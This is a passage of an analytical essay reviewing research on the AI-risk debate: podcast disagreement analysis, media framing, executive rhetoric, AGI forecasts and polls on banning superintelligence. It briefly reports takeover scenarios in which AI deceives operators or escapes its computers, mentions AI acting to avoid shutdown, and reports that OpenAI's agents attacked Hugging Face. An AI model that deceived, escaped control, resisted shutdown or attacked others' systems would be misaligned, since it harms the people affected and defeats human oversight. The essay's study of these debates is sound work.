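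People can also agree on every forecast but want different things. A patient with an incurable disease and a healthy parent of small children might both accept that the total risk is 8 per cent. The patient may think it worth taking for the chance of a cure, and the parent may not.

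## What studies of the debate have found

Well-known people who argue about AI in public seem to disagree less often over values than over how AI works and what it will do, according to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). The study used language models to pick out 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from 364 guest appearances on Lex Fridman's podcast between April 2018 and March 2026.

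### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

The language models listed the premises behind each conclusion and sorted them into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. They then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, including those of guests who had never met. The 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions formed 9,182 pairs after Koçak and colleagues removed those in which both conclusions came from the same person.

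When two conclusions clashed, the models searched for the premises responsible. A disagreement counted as a "root" if settling another disagreement would not resolve it. For example, if two guests disagree about whether safety measures can keep up with AI only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, the root is their disagreement about the speed of improvement.

| Kind of premise, on existential risk | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
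|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The guests talked a great deal about facts, but most of their disagreements had other roots. The most common were causal claims, such as the claim that friendly AIs could stop a rogue one. Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, so a few unusual guests could distort the results. Koçak and colleagues therefore resampled the conclusions 2,000 times and still found causal claims overrepresented by between 6 and 17 percentage points.

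The roots of disagreement were different for other subjects. In disputes about jobs, nearly half were forecasts. Values and definitions mattered more in disputes about AI companions, where guests often disagreed about whether a friendship with a chatbot is a real friendship. But that comparison rests on only 65 conclusions, and the difference may be due to chance.

Guests often leave their values unstated, and the software had to infer about two fifths of the value judgments, so it could have missed some conflicts over values. Koçak and colleagues reply that in an earlier project, experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months discussing their differences and also turned out to disagree mainly about causes and forecasts. This is good support, because those experts could question each other about anything left unsaid. But even months of discussion produced little agreement, which gives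 less reason to hope that research will bring the two sides together.

Koçak and colleagues also counted the causal stories on each side. The most common story among pessimists was loss of control, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans. Twelve speakers used it in 14 arguments. Pessimists also argued 11 times that technology is outpacing human oversight. Among optimists, ten speakers each argued once that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Optimists also argued six times that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm, because people design it and it does not evolve.

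At most 14 of the 106 pessimistic conclusions rest on the story about a misaligned superintelligence, so most of the pessimists were relying on something else. Koçak and colleagues summarise the optimists' replies as "gradualism and design", but gradualism can mean either that superintelligence will arrive in small steps, possibly within a few years, or that there is no near-term path to it.

### A contradiction that may not be one

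One of the pairs consists of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and that developers can manage them by improving their systems gradually. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, which he compared to building a perpetual motion machine. The software found seven disagreements between them and traced these to three roots:

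- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace,
- whether many good AIs could contain a rogue one,
- whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

Most listeners would struggle to extract this useful summary from hours of conversation. It also shows that few of the disagreements are about goals, since both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

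However, their conclusions may be compatible. An aircraft engineer can say that the risk of crashes is manageable and also that nobody can guarantee there will never be another crash. The software marked the two men's conclusions as contradictory, although it was supposed to do that only if the same person could not hold both. The first root has a similar problem. LeCun predicted that superintelligence would emerge gradually, and Yampolskiy predicted that AI systems would keep improving and eventually modify themselves, but both could happen. The two men clearly disagree about whether people would survive a serious failure, but that is the subject of the other two roots.

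The software classified 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk as contradictory, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on relationships. If it often mistakes "manageable" and "not guaranteed" for opposites, the 82 per cent figure is too high, and the debate about extinction is less polarised than it looks.

Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. In an earlier version, they had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. But they compared the chains with summaries written by language models, so they would not have noticed if a summary misrepresented the interview. They also did not check the later step, in which the software decided which conclusions contradict each other. Koçak and colleagues used models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's chief executive is one of the guests. Nothing suggests that this skewed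 the results, but people could check by classifying a few hundred pairs of conclusions by hand.

### Why so few disputes look like disputes about words

Definitions account for only 4 per cent of the roots on existential risk. This seems to count against the idea that much of the argument about superintelligence comes from people using the word differently, but a method like this one could easily miss such differences.

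If two guests give different dates for superintelligence because they define it differently, the software will probably record conflicting forecasts unless they state their definitions. Guests left about 40 per cent of the definitions in their arguments unstated, and any that a language model supplies are guesses.

The guests also rarely discussed terminology. Only four of the 3,215 topic labels that Koçak and colleagues assigned to the conclusions were for terminology or the boundaries of definitions. So the 4 per cent figure is decent evidence that guests seldom argue openly about definitions, but weak evidence that they mean the same thing. A better test would replace "superintelligence" in each interview with the speaker's own description of the system and count how many disagreements between forecasts remained.

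Some disagreements are also hard to classify even when both speakers are clear. On the podcast, Marc Andreessen said that arguments about existential risk contain no testable hypotheses and are therefore speculation. In a separate interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific danger, the moment when a system can first deceive its operators or escape from its computers. The software classified the testability of such arguments as a factual disagreement, and the question of what counts as science as a definitional disagreement that follows from it.

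It could just as well have treated the definition of "testable" as the root of the disagreement. If Andreessen and Yudkowsky agreed on what makes a claim testable, they might quickly agree on whether this one is. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five categories don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence.

### What newspapers and professionals talk about

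A podcast host chooses his guests, and most of them are unusually prominent. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on a broader range of sources. The researchers analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts, the latest from April 2023. They also interviewed 44 AI professionals, 13 of them twice, in 2021 and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

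Anthis and colleagues used software to group words that appear in similar contexts. One group from Twitter, which they labelled "Existential Risk", had "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out" at its centre. Pragmatists complain that optimists and catastrophists tell versions of the same story, and at least on Twitter the two stories seem to have shared a vocabulary, since "utopia" appeared so close to "wipe out". But the grouping can't show whether the same people used both words, or whether they meant them as promises, warnings or jokes.

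One group of newspaper articles, labelled as campaigns about existential risk, contained the term "doomsday" but also "autonomous weapons", so some of the articles were probably about military robots, which can be dangerous without being superintelligent. A reader who relied on the label alone could overestimate how much journalists wrote about superintelligence.

The software also analyzes only a small part of each newspaper article. Anthis and colleagues kept only the text within two sentences of a search term such as "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot", an average of 84 words out of 789 per article. This is enough to identify a subject but often too little to identify a frame in Entman's sense, because a journalist may describe the problem in the first paragraph and the remedy in the last. Anthis and colleagues rightly present their word groups only as building blocks of frames.

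From the texts and the interviews together, they identified three main debates:

- **Method:** do engineers design an AI's abilities, or do the abilities emerge when they train larger models on more data?
- **Mind:** is an AI a tool or something more like a co-worker?
- **Morality:** should people slow AI down or speed it up?

The debate about method closely resembles what Koçak and colleagues found among the podcast guests. They say the dispute over existential risk is about whether AI is an artefact that its makers can anticipate and control, or a process whose failures people cannot foresee. The two teams used very different material, so this division is probably real and not just a product of one team's software.

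The answer to this question doesn't determine what someone thinks about risk, however. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the idea of emerging abilities can frighten people, because it makes AI seem unpredictable, and can also attract investors, who hope the next model will do something new. One interviewee, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory whom they call Ryan, thought that even a "superintelligent" AI would have no point of view. He pictured millions of personalities and probably no overarching goal. The usual takeover story requires a system that pursues its goals consistently, so it is much less likely on Ryan's view, although he thinks the AI's abilities could be enormous.

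When the interviewees discussed whether AI is good or bad, they tended to stress either the benefits or the dangers, rarely both. One said he would "switch off completely" when he heard words like "catastrophic". This seems to support the idea of separate camps, although the same person can stress different things at different times. An interviewee called Raymond warned in 2021 that an ill-intentioned person with AI tools could cause great destruction, and in 2023 he said AI might pull humanity out of its "current downward spiral". A researcher who read only one of these interviews could have put him in either camp, depending on which one it was.

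Anthis and colleagues also suggest that warnings about superintelligence can attract investment in it. A campaigner might say that superintelligence is coming and that governments therefore need to regulate it, but investors might remember only that it is coming and hurry to fund it. Their example is a 2023 post in which Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of OpenAI's goal, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one founder's recollection, and it doesn't show that warnings usually backfire. Anthis and colleagues did not measure the effects of any frame.

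The interviewees were English-speaking professionals who attended AI events on LinkedIn, and half lived in the United States. They probably know more about AI than most people and may view it more favorably.

### Counting the word itself

Neither team gives a good picture of how often people use "superintelligence". Anthis and colleagues print only a selection of their word groups, and none has that name. They cite Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who in 2017 analysed 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Both frames are therefore older than ChatGPT and most of today's campaigns and companies.

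Counting uses of the word "superintelligence" would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret. Articles about hiring at Meta Superintelligence Labs or about Trump's order contain the word even if they don't mention a machine that outthinks humanity. If the count had doubled between 2024 and 2026, the cause could be more concern about such a machine, more product launches or a president's choice of words. To tell these apart, researchers would have to read a sample of the articles and record what the word refers to in each.

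Software that groups words by context doesn't solve this problem. It gives each word a single position based on all the sentences it appears in, so a word with two meanings ends up somewhere between them. The newspaper articles Anthis and colleagues collected also end a year before Meta named its division and more than two years before Trump's order, so they can't show how either affected the use of the word.

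### Scoring what executives write

Companies have far more power over the vocabulary than most podcast guests. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 texts, two each by seven people who run or fund AI companies: Altman, Andreessen, Dario Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He defines "techno-supremacy doctrine" as an excessive and often uncritical trust in technology as the best way to solve complex social problems.

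He tagged sentences that express this trust or contradict it, and gave each tag one or two points. He then calculated the points per 1,000 words. The main score is the points for the doctrine minus the points against it. A second score measures balance by dividing the smaller of the two totals by their sum, so 0 means a completely one-sided text and 0.5 an even one.

Most of the texts moderately favoured the doctrine. Both of Andreessen's were strongly and one-sidedly in favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly against. Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a better or even utopian future with the claim that technology is the main force behind progress. Authors most often responded to a concern about AI by acknowledging it, but Pérez-Urbina found that they often did this only as a step towards proposing more technology.

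The scores depend heavily on how many points each tag gets. Suppose a 1,000-word essay has three sentences that call technology the main driver of progress, each adding two points, and five that admit a risk, each subtracting one. The essay scores 6 − 5 = 1 and leans towards the doctrine. If every tag were worth one point, it would score 3 − 5 = −2 and lean against it. Pérez-Urbina chose his weights because he considers core beliefs and forceful dismissals more important than particular applications, but another careful reader might choose different ones. He says the scores are only a guide to which texts deserve a closer look.

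What he scores also differs from what he wants to measure. An author gets one point for the doctrine for refuting a concern, even if the refutation is correct, and two for proposing a technical solution, whether or not it works. Counting sentences can show how much an author promotes technology, but not whether the author trusts it too much, because that depends on whether the technology deserves the trust.

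Pérez-Urbina concludes that the executives became more polarised after the release of ChatGPT, with a general increase in support for the doctrine. However, fourteen texts are very few for identifying a trend. He also preferred texts of different types by the same author, which gives a fuller picture of each person but makes comparisons over time harder. Amodei's essay on the benefits of AI sounds more hopeful than his remarks on a safety policy a year earlier, but this could reflect the different subjects rather than a change in his views.

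He set rules for choosing the texts, which left less room for cherry-picking. The rules excluded speeches, interviews and social media posts, so Elon Musk, who had published nothing long enough, is missing. He collected the texts in March 2025, so they don't include the essays in which Altman and Mark Zuckerberg promised superintelligence that summer.

### Do the three camps hold up?

In *VET* (2026), Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, offers the most explicit scheme for sorting opinions about AI. She classifies them by the speaker's view of how good or bad AI is (valence), how well it works (effectiveness) and how fast it will improve, spread and change society (trajectory). From these she derives four narratives that she considers common in the American media. "Hype" and "Doom" both describe AI as powerful and fast-moving, with good results in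 Hype and bad ones in Doom. "Denial" and "Normalcy" cover views that AI is weaker or will take longer to matter, and Normalcy is the more moderate of the two.

The table compares how the three schemes treat some of the same people.

| Speaker | Koçak and colleagues | Morris | Pérez-Urbina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Optimistic about existential risk | Hype | Strongly for the doctrine, twice |
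| Yudkowsky | Pessimistic about existential risk | Doom | Not an executive |
| Altman | Optimistic about jobs | Hype, but also listed under Doom as a signatory | "The Intelligence Age" strongly for the doctrine |
| Amodei | – | Hype, but also listed under Doom as a signatory | One text strongly against, one a "benign" form |

Altman and Amodei are harder to place in Morris's categories than Andreessen and Yudkowsky, because both wrote essays that she counts as Hype and both signed the 2023 statement on extinction that she discusses under Doom. She notes that some signatories may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero. If so, the essays would be consistent with the statement, and signing it wouldn't make someone a catastrophist.

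Optimism and catastrophism therefore work better as labels for arguments than for people. Even a single argument can be mixed. Of the 1,047 podcast conclusions that dealt with more than one topic, 174 took different attitudes to different topics.

The pragmatic position is the hardest to find in these schemes. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, said on the podcast that current risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from systems being too capable. Most pragmatists would agree. Koçak and colleagues recorded his view as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability, because they had no separate category for it. Their optimists about existential risk also include the people who see no near-term path to superintelligence, some of whom may not want anyone to build it. The 87 optimistic conclusions are therefore not all endorsements of the case that Altman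 and Andreessen make.

Morris asks about ability and speed separately, so her scheme better captures the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI works well but will still take decades to transform the economy. On a single scale from unimpressed to impressed, they would look half-hearted or confused. Anthis and colleagues mention another scheme with room for such views, by Fabrizio Gilardi and others, which divides the news into narratives about existential risk, acceleration, immediate harm to society and a balance of risks.

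However, none of Morris's three questions is about what governments or companies should do. Suleyman, who wants to build superintelligence only with limits, fits under Hype or Doom depending on the passage. Pérez-Urbina's category "benign techno-optimism" is closer to Suleyman's position. It covers authors who have high hopes for technology but also propose political and legal controls on it. Pérez-Urbina put a 2024 text by Suleyman in this category, along with Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace".

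Morris also judges the views she is sorting. "Hype", "Doom" and "Denial" are names that opponents use, and hardly anyone would accept them as descriptions of their own views. She warns that Doom narratives may lead the public to overestimate "extremely low-probability events". Catastrophists dispute that the probability is so low, so in explaining her scheme she also tells readers that one side is wrong. Her examples illustrate the four narratives, but they can't show how common each one is because she did not draw them from a systematic sample.

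In summarizing Yudkowsky's book, Morris makes the same kind of mistake about definitions that its readers sometimes make. She writes that he essentially argues that superintelligent systems would "by definition" develop their own goals and be able to defeat humanity. The ability to defeat humanity does roughly follow from the definition that Yudkowsky and Soares use, but they base their claim about goals on how engineers train AI. That argument may fail, but a reader who relied on Morris's summary would not know it existed.

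## What surveys show about definitions and wording

In 2023, AI researchers dated two descriptions of almost the same event, and their dates were 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and a 50 per cent chance of "full automation of labour" by 2116. The definitions are:

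- **High-level machine intelligence:** unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour:** for any occupation, machines could be built to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Every task and every occupation

A surgeon's occupation is made up of tasks, such as reading a scan, making an incision and deciding when to stop. If machines can do every task, they can do all of these, so the milestone for occupations should not come long after the one for tasks. It might even come slightly earlier, since it requires only that somebody could build the machines. Slow adoption can't explain the gap between the two milestones either, because researchers were told to "think feasibility, not adoption".

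The two dates come from the same survey in the same year, but the definitions may not account for the whole 69-year gap between them. The questions asked just beforehand may explain part of it. Before estimating a date for full automation, the researchers who were asked about it had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a priest or a nanny will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

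*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also found this gap when it surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. They put full automation 122 years away, much later than high-level machine intelligence. The 2022 survey's date for full automation was 2164, so the forecast moved by 48 years in a single year and probably doesn't reflect a settled opinion.

Most readers have heard only the earlier date, which comes from the forecasts for tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that these forecasts have been reported far more widely than those for occupations, and it combines the two into one estimate. This prevents anyone from picking the date they prefer, but it averages answers that contradict each other.

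*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defines "human-level machine intelligence" as machines doing more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a lower standard than AI Impacts sets for a term with nearly the same name. The hypothetical system that beat the median professional on 98 tasks out of 100 would meet the 2019 definition if the tasks were representative, but the other two tasks would make it fail AI Impacts' definition.

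### Forecasts from 2028 to 2116

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has two questions about AGI. One concerns "weakly general AI", which must hold a convincing typed conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The other concerns the "first general AI system", which must hold a longer conversation that includes images and sound, and control a robot that can assemble a model car.

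The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. It defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| What people forecast | Forecasters | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2028 |
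| First general AI system | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2032 |
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| The same | AI experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, whereas the superforecasters' answer of 2047 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The two answers therefore agree less closely than they seem to. The experts on the panel answered 2050 on the same assumption. They put the chance of AGI before 2100 at about 80 per cent, so their answer means roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, half of 80.

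The best evidence that definitions matter comes from comparing rows with the same kind of forecaster and the same date. Changing the target adds four years on Metaculus and 69 in the AI Impacts survey. The 18-year gap between Metaculus's second question and the panel's experts is harder to interpret because the panel's definition requires far more professional skill but excludes physical work, while Metaculus's requires a robot. Metaculus users may also expect faster progress than the experts do.

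The panel's AGI question counts AGI as having arrived when most panellists agree that it has, so the experts are partly forecasting each other's opinions. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, shows how easily such forecasts can be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported an answer about a scenario of rapid progress as a plain probability, and corrected it after criticism. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best. An expert could predict that while being certain that most panellists would not choose the scenario, so the answer is very different from giving rapid progress a 23 per cent chance.

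### Polls on stopping superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting a prohibition, which made public opinion part of the argument. The institute's own poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), finished about two weeks before the statement appeared. The AI Policy Institute, which promotes AI regulation, polled likely voters in June 2026 and published every question in *AI Toplines* (2026).

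Two more polls followed in September, after Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about the proposal. In a poll for Politico, the London research firm Public First asked about pausing AI, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results.

| Poll | Sample | What people could support | For | Against | Undecided |
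|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% | 32% | About 4% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies show they can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Same poll | Same | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, instead of no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Same poll | Same | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, instead of guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
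| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | About 7% |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause on AI development | 48% | 31% | 22% |

The 32 per cent against in the first row includes 16 per cent whom Bryson Gillette classed as "ambiguous", so firm opposition was lower.

Only Bryson Gillette gave people a full definition, describing superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This is close to the usual scholarly sense of superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute's ban is much broader, as it would stop anyone from building "AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" until research had proved them safe. That would include a chatbot only slightly better than current ones, so the 63 per cent and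 the 21 per cent do not really measure opinion about superintelligence.

### Compared with what?

Support for the AI Policy Institute's ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails than when it was no regulation. The same people answered both questions on the same days, and the ban was worded almost identically, so differences in the sample or the news can't explain the gap.

The respondents may have been consistent. Someone who prefers guardrails to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, would choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when the alternative is guardrails. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63 per cent this way, as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for prohibition. It found the same pattern with local data centres. Support for banning them was 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres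 with no AI rules and 38 per cent when the alternative came with guardrails.

But the guardrails option is very attractive as written, because it promises safeguards that would stop people from making bioweapons with AI and stop AI from escaping human control. Catastrophists doubt that anyone knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence. A respondent who took the option at face value was choosing between a ban and a solution to the problem that makes catastrophists want a ban. The 66 per cent might have been smaller if the option had said that companies would try to prevent these things but might fail.

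Answers also depend on which kind of AI a survey describes. Besides superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette described "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17 per cent thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, compared with 30 per cent for superhuman AI.

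This is the closest any of these polls comes to testing a definition, but the two texts differed in more than the definition. The text on expert-level AI mentioned critics who warn of "significant" risks, while the text on superhuman AI called the risks "extreme". The second text also included a forecast that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. These differences in wording may explain some of the 13-point difference.

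### The same percentage for three questions

Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63 per cent of Americans in a September 2023 AI Policy Institute poll wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's figure in 2025 was 64 per cent, and the AI Policy Institute's in June 2026 was 63. These figures are similar, but that does not necessarily mean public opinion has barely moved since 2023.

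The three percentages are similar, but they come from different questions and measure different opinions. In 2023, people endorsed prevention as a goal, and Vox's article treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing. In 2025, fewer than half of the 64 per cent wanted a permanent prohibition, and the rest would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe. In 2026, people preferred a temporary ban to having no rules.

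General concern about AI seems to have been steady. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023, 50 per cent in June 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026. A change in public mood is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between the polls of October 2025 and June 2026. It is a more plausible explanation for results from September 2026, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime.

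Data for Progress and Public First published their results about a week apart, and their figures for support differ by 20 points. The polls asked about different policies. One sampled likely voters and the other all adults, and between the two polls Amodei called for a slower pace. Public First also had three times as many undecided respondents. Without undecided respondents, support is 73 per cent in one poll and 61 per cent in the other, so about 8 of the 20 points come from the difference in how many people were undecided.

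### China and cures

Few of the questions in the table mention the drawbacks of a ban. The AI Policy Institute did mention a possible drawback elsewhere in its June poll, when it asked about shared international safety standards and told people that opponents feared adversaries like China would "continue developing AI without restrictions". Support was 55 per cent, with 26 per cent opposed and 19 per cent unsure. That is the weakest result for any of its safety proposals, though standards shared with foreign governments might be less popular even without the reference to China.

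The argument about China does not always persuade people. The 2023 poll put it in five ways, and most respondents rejected it each time. When Gallup asked people to choose between safety and speed, 80 per cent preferred to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, 9 per cent wanted the government to prioritise developing AI quickly even if it meant fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. However, Gallup asked about AI rules in general, and slower development is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence.

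*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which people rated the importance of several goals separately. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The ratings show the order of people's priorities, but respondents did not have to choose between the goals.

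CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans in its September poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China and also wanted development to slow down. The poll didn't make them choose between the two, though both can happen only if China slows down too or is already far behind.

Bryson Gillette asked whether each of several benefits was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and whether each of several risks was a good reason not to. Solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason for 67 per cent of respondents, and possible human extinction was a good reason against for 66 per cent, so at least 33 per cent must have accepted both. It is reasonable to hold both views, but the answers don't show what chance of extinction people would accept for the sake of a medical cure.

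The description of the benefit may also matter. Eighty-three per cent of people considered "curing diseases" a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but only 58 per cent considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Perhaps people trusted the more capable system less, or perhaps many want cures for diseases but have doubts about living forever.

### Agreeing with whatever the pollster says

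Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, because agreeing is polite and takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias. Suppose a fifth of respondents agree with anything and the others are split 60 to 40 in favour of a ban. Then 68 per cent will agree that governments should ban superintelligence, but if the pollster reverses the statement, a majority of 52 per cent will agree that governments should not ban it.

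The 82 per cent figure in the table comes from an agree-or-disagree question with no opposing argument, so agreement bias probably raised it. The bias is unlikely to explain the majority, because even if a fifth of the sample would have agreed with any statement, about 78 per cent of the rest agreed with this one.

In the same poll, 84 per cent agreed with another statement, that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. This statement has a separate flaw because it combines two claims. A person who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately.

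Bryson Gillette's results also suggest that some people approve of nearly anything that sounds responsible. About 73 per cent supported regulating advanced AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. An immediate pause had 64 per cent support, and regulating AI like software had more. So at least 37 per cent of respondents supported both the pharmaceutical and the software model, although companies usually release software without asking a regulator.

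### Opinions formed during the interview

Many people will answer a question about something they have never considered. In an American study from around 1980, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had invented. Most people have heard of AI, but far fewer probably already have a view on the conditions for lifting a prohibition on superintelligence.

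How many people say they are uncertain depends on the answer options. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 19 per cent were uncertain. In 2026, the Associated Press and NORC found that 64 per cent thought it was developing too fast, with almost everyone choosing a side. Most of the apparent 15-point rise could be due to uncertain people picking an answer, because about 60 per cent of those who had an opinion in 2023 said "too fast".

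The post on the AIMS survey also gives two versions of an AI Policy Institute question from 2023. In both, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down. The share who wanted to speed it up was 8 per cent in the short version and 15 per cent in the more detailed one. The extra detail seems to have given undecided people a reason to object to a slowdown.

Pollsters can give respondents something to base an answer on by presenting arguments from both sides first. University of Maryland researchers did this in a 2025 survey on autonomous weapons, described by CISSM, and 74 per cent of respondents then favoured a treaty banning lethal ones. Answers given this way are less useful for predicting how the public will react to a bill, since most voters will not have read a balanced briefing.

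In Bryson Gillette's poll, 72 per cent of respondents who scored high on a test of knowledge about current AI wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed until proven safe, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored low. This is only limited evidence that ignorance doesn't drive the opposition, because the test gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who worry about AI are more likely to have read about such cases, so the test partly measured concern.

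### Who pays for the poll

Advocacy groups paid for much of this polling, and a sponsor can influence the result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions, their order and which number goes in the headline. In one case, two correct figures came from the same answers. The Future of Life Institute emphasised that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, while the headline section of Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* used the 30 per cent who said "never".

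A pollster with no campaign to promote also has to choose whether to count mild concern. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69 per cent of Americans were concerned about this in the summer of 2025. That total includes 28 per cent who were only "somewhat" concerned, while 41 per cent were very or extremely concerned.

The AI Policy Institute deserves some credit for publishing its full wording along with the result that only 21 per cent preferred a ban to guardrails, though that result also suits an organisation that promotes regulation. The demand for human control is the finding least likely to be a product of sponsorship, because the Associated Press and NORC, which are not campaigning for anything, also found that about 8 in 10 people want it.

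For some findings, a poll's sample may matter more than its sponsor. The AI Policy Institute recruited people who had volunteered for online panels, and found that concern about AI rose with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those 65 and over. The Associated Press and NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. The two polls asked different questions, but an article about young people's views of AI could reach opposite conclusions depending on which poll it used.

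### What people take the word to mean

None of these polls included a question about what people think "superintelligence" means. Bryson Gillette defined "superhuman AI" for respondents, and the AI Policy Institute used phrases such as "smarter than humans" without saying which humans. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked about AI that "became more intelligent than humans", without specifying how much more, and 17 per cent of respondents expected it to be mostly beneficial.

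Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he pictures self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway. He also mentioned *The Terminator*. The trucks would not need superintelligence, while the film's machines fight a war against humanity, so his answer to a question about banning superintelligence might depend on which he had in mind.

Pollsters could find out what people understand by "superintelligence" by asking them to describe it in their own words before offering a definition. This would be worth doing soon, because the US government has used the name for AI in general since September 2026. If a pollster now asks Americans whether to ban superintelligence, some may think the question is about the software on their phones.

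## What experiments on framing have found

Experiments in which people read randomly assigned texts suggest that a text can change what people believe about AI more easily than what they want governments to do, though few researchers have measured both.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of the term "superintelligence" claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the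 prose would be similar across subjects.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed some of these ratings, in points. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. A dash means the study did not include that rating.

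| Rating | Study 1, 3,000 people | Study 2, 3,000 people | Study 3, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
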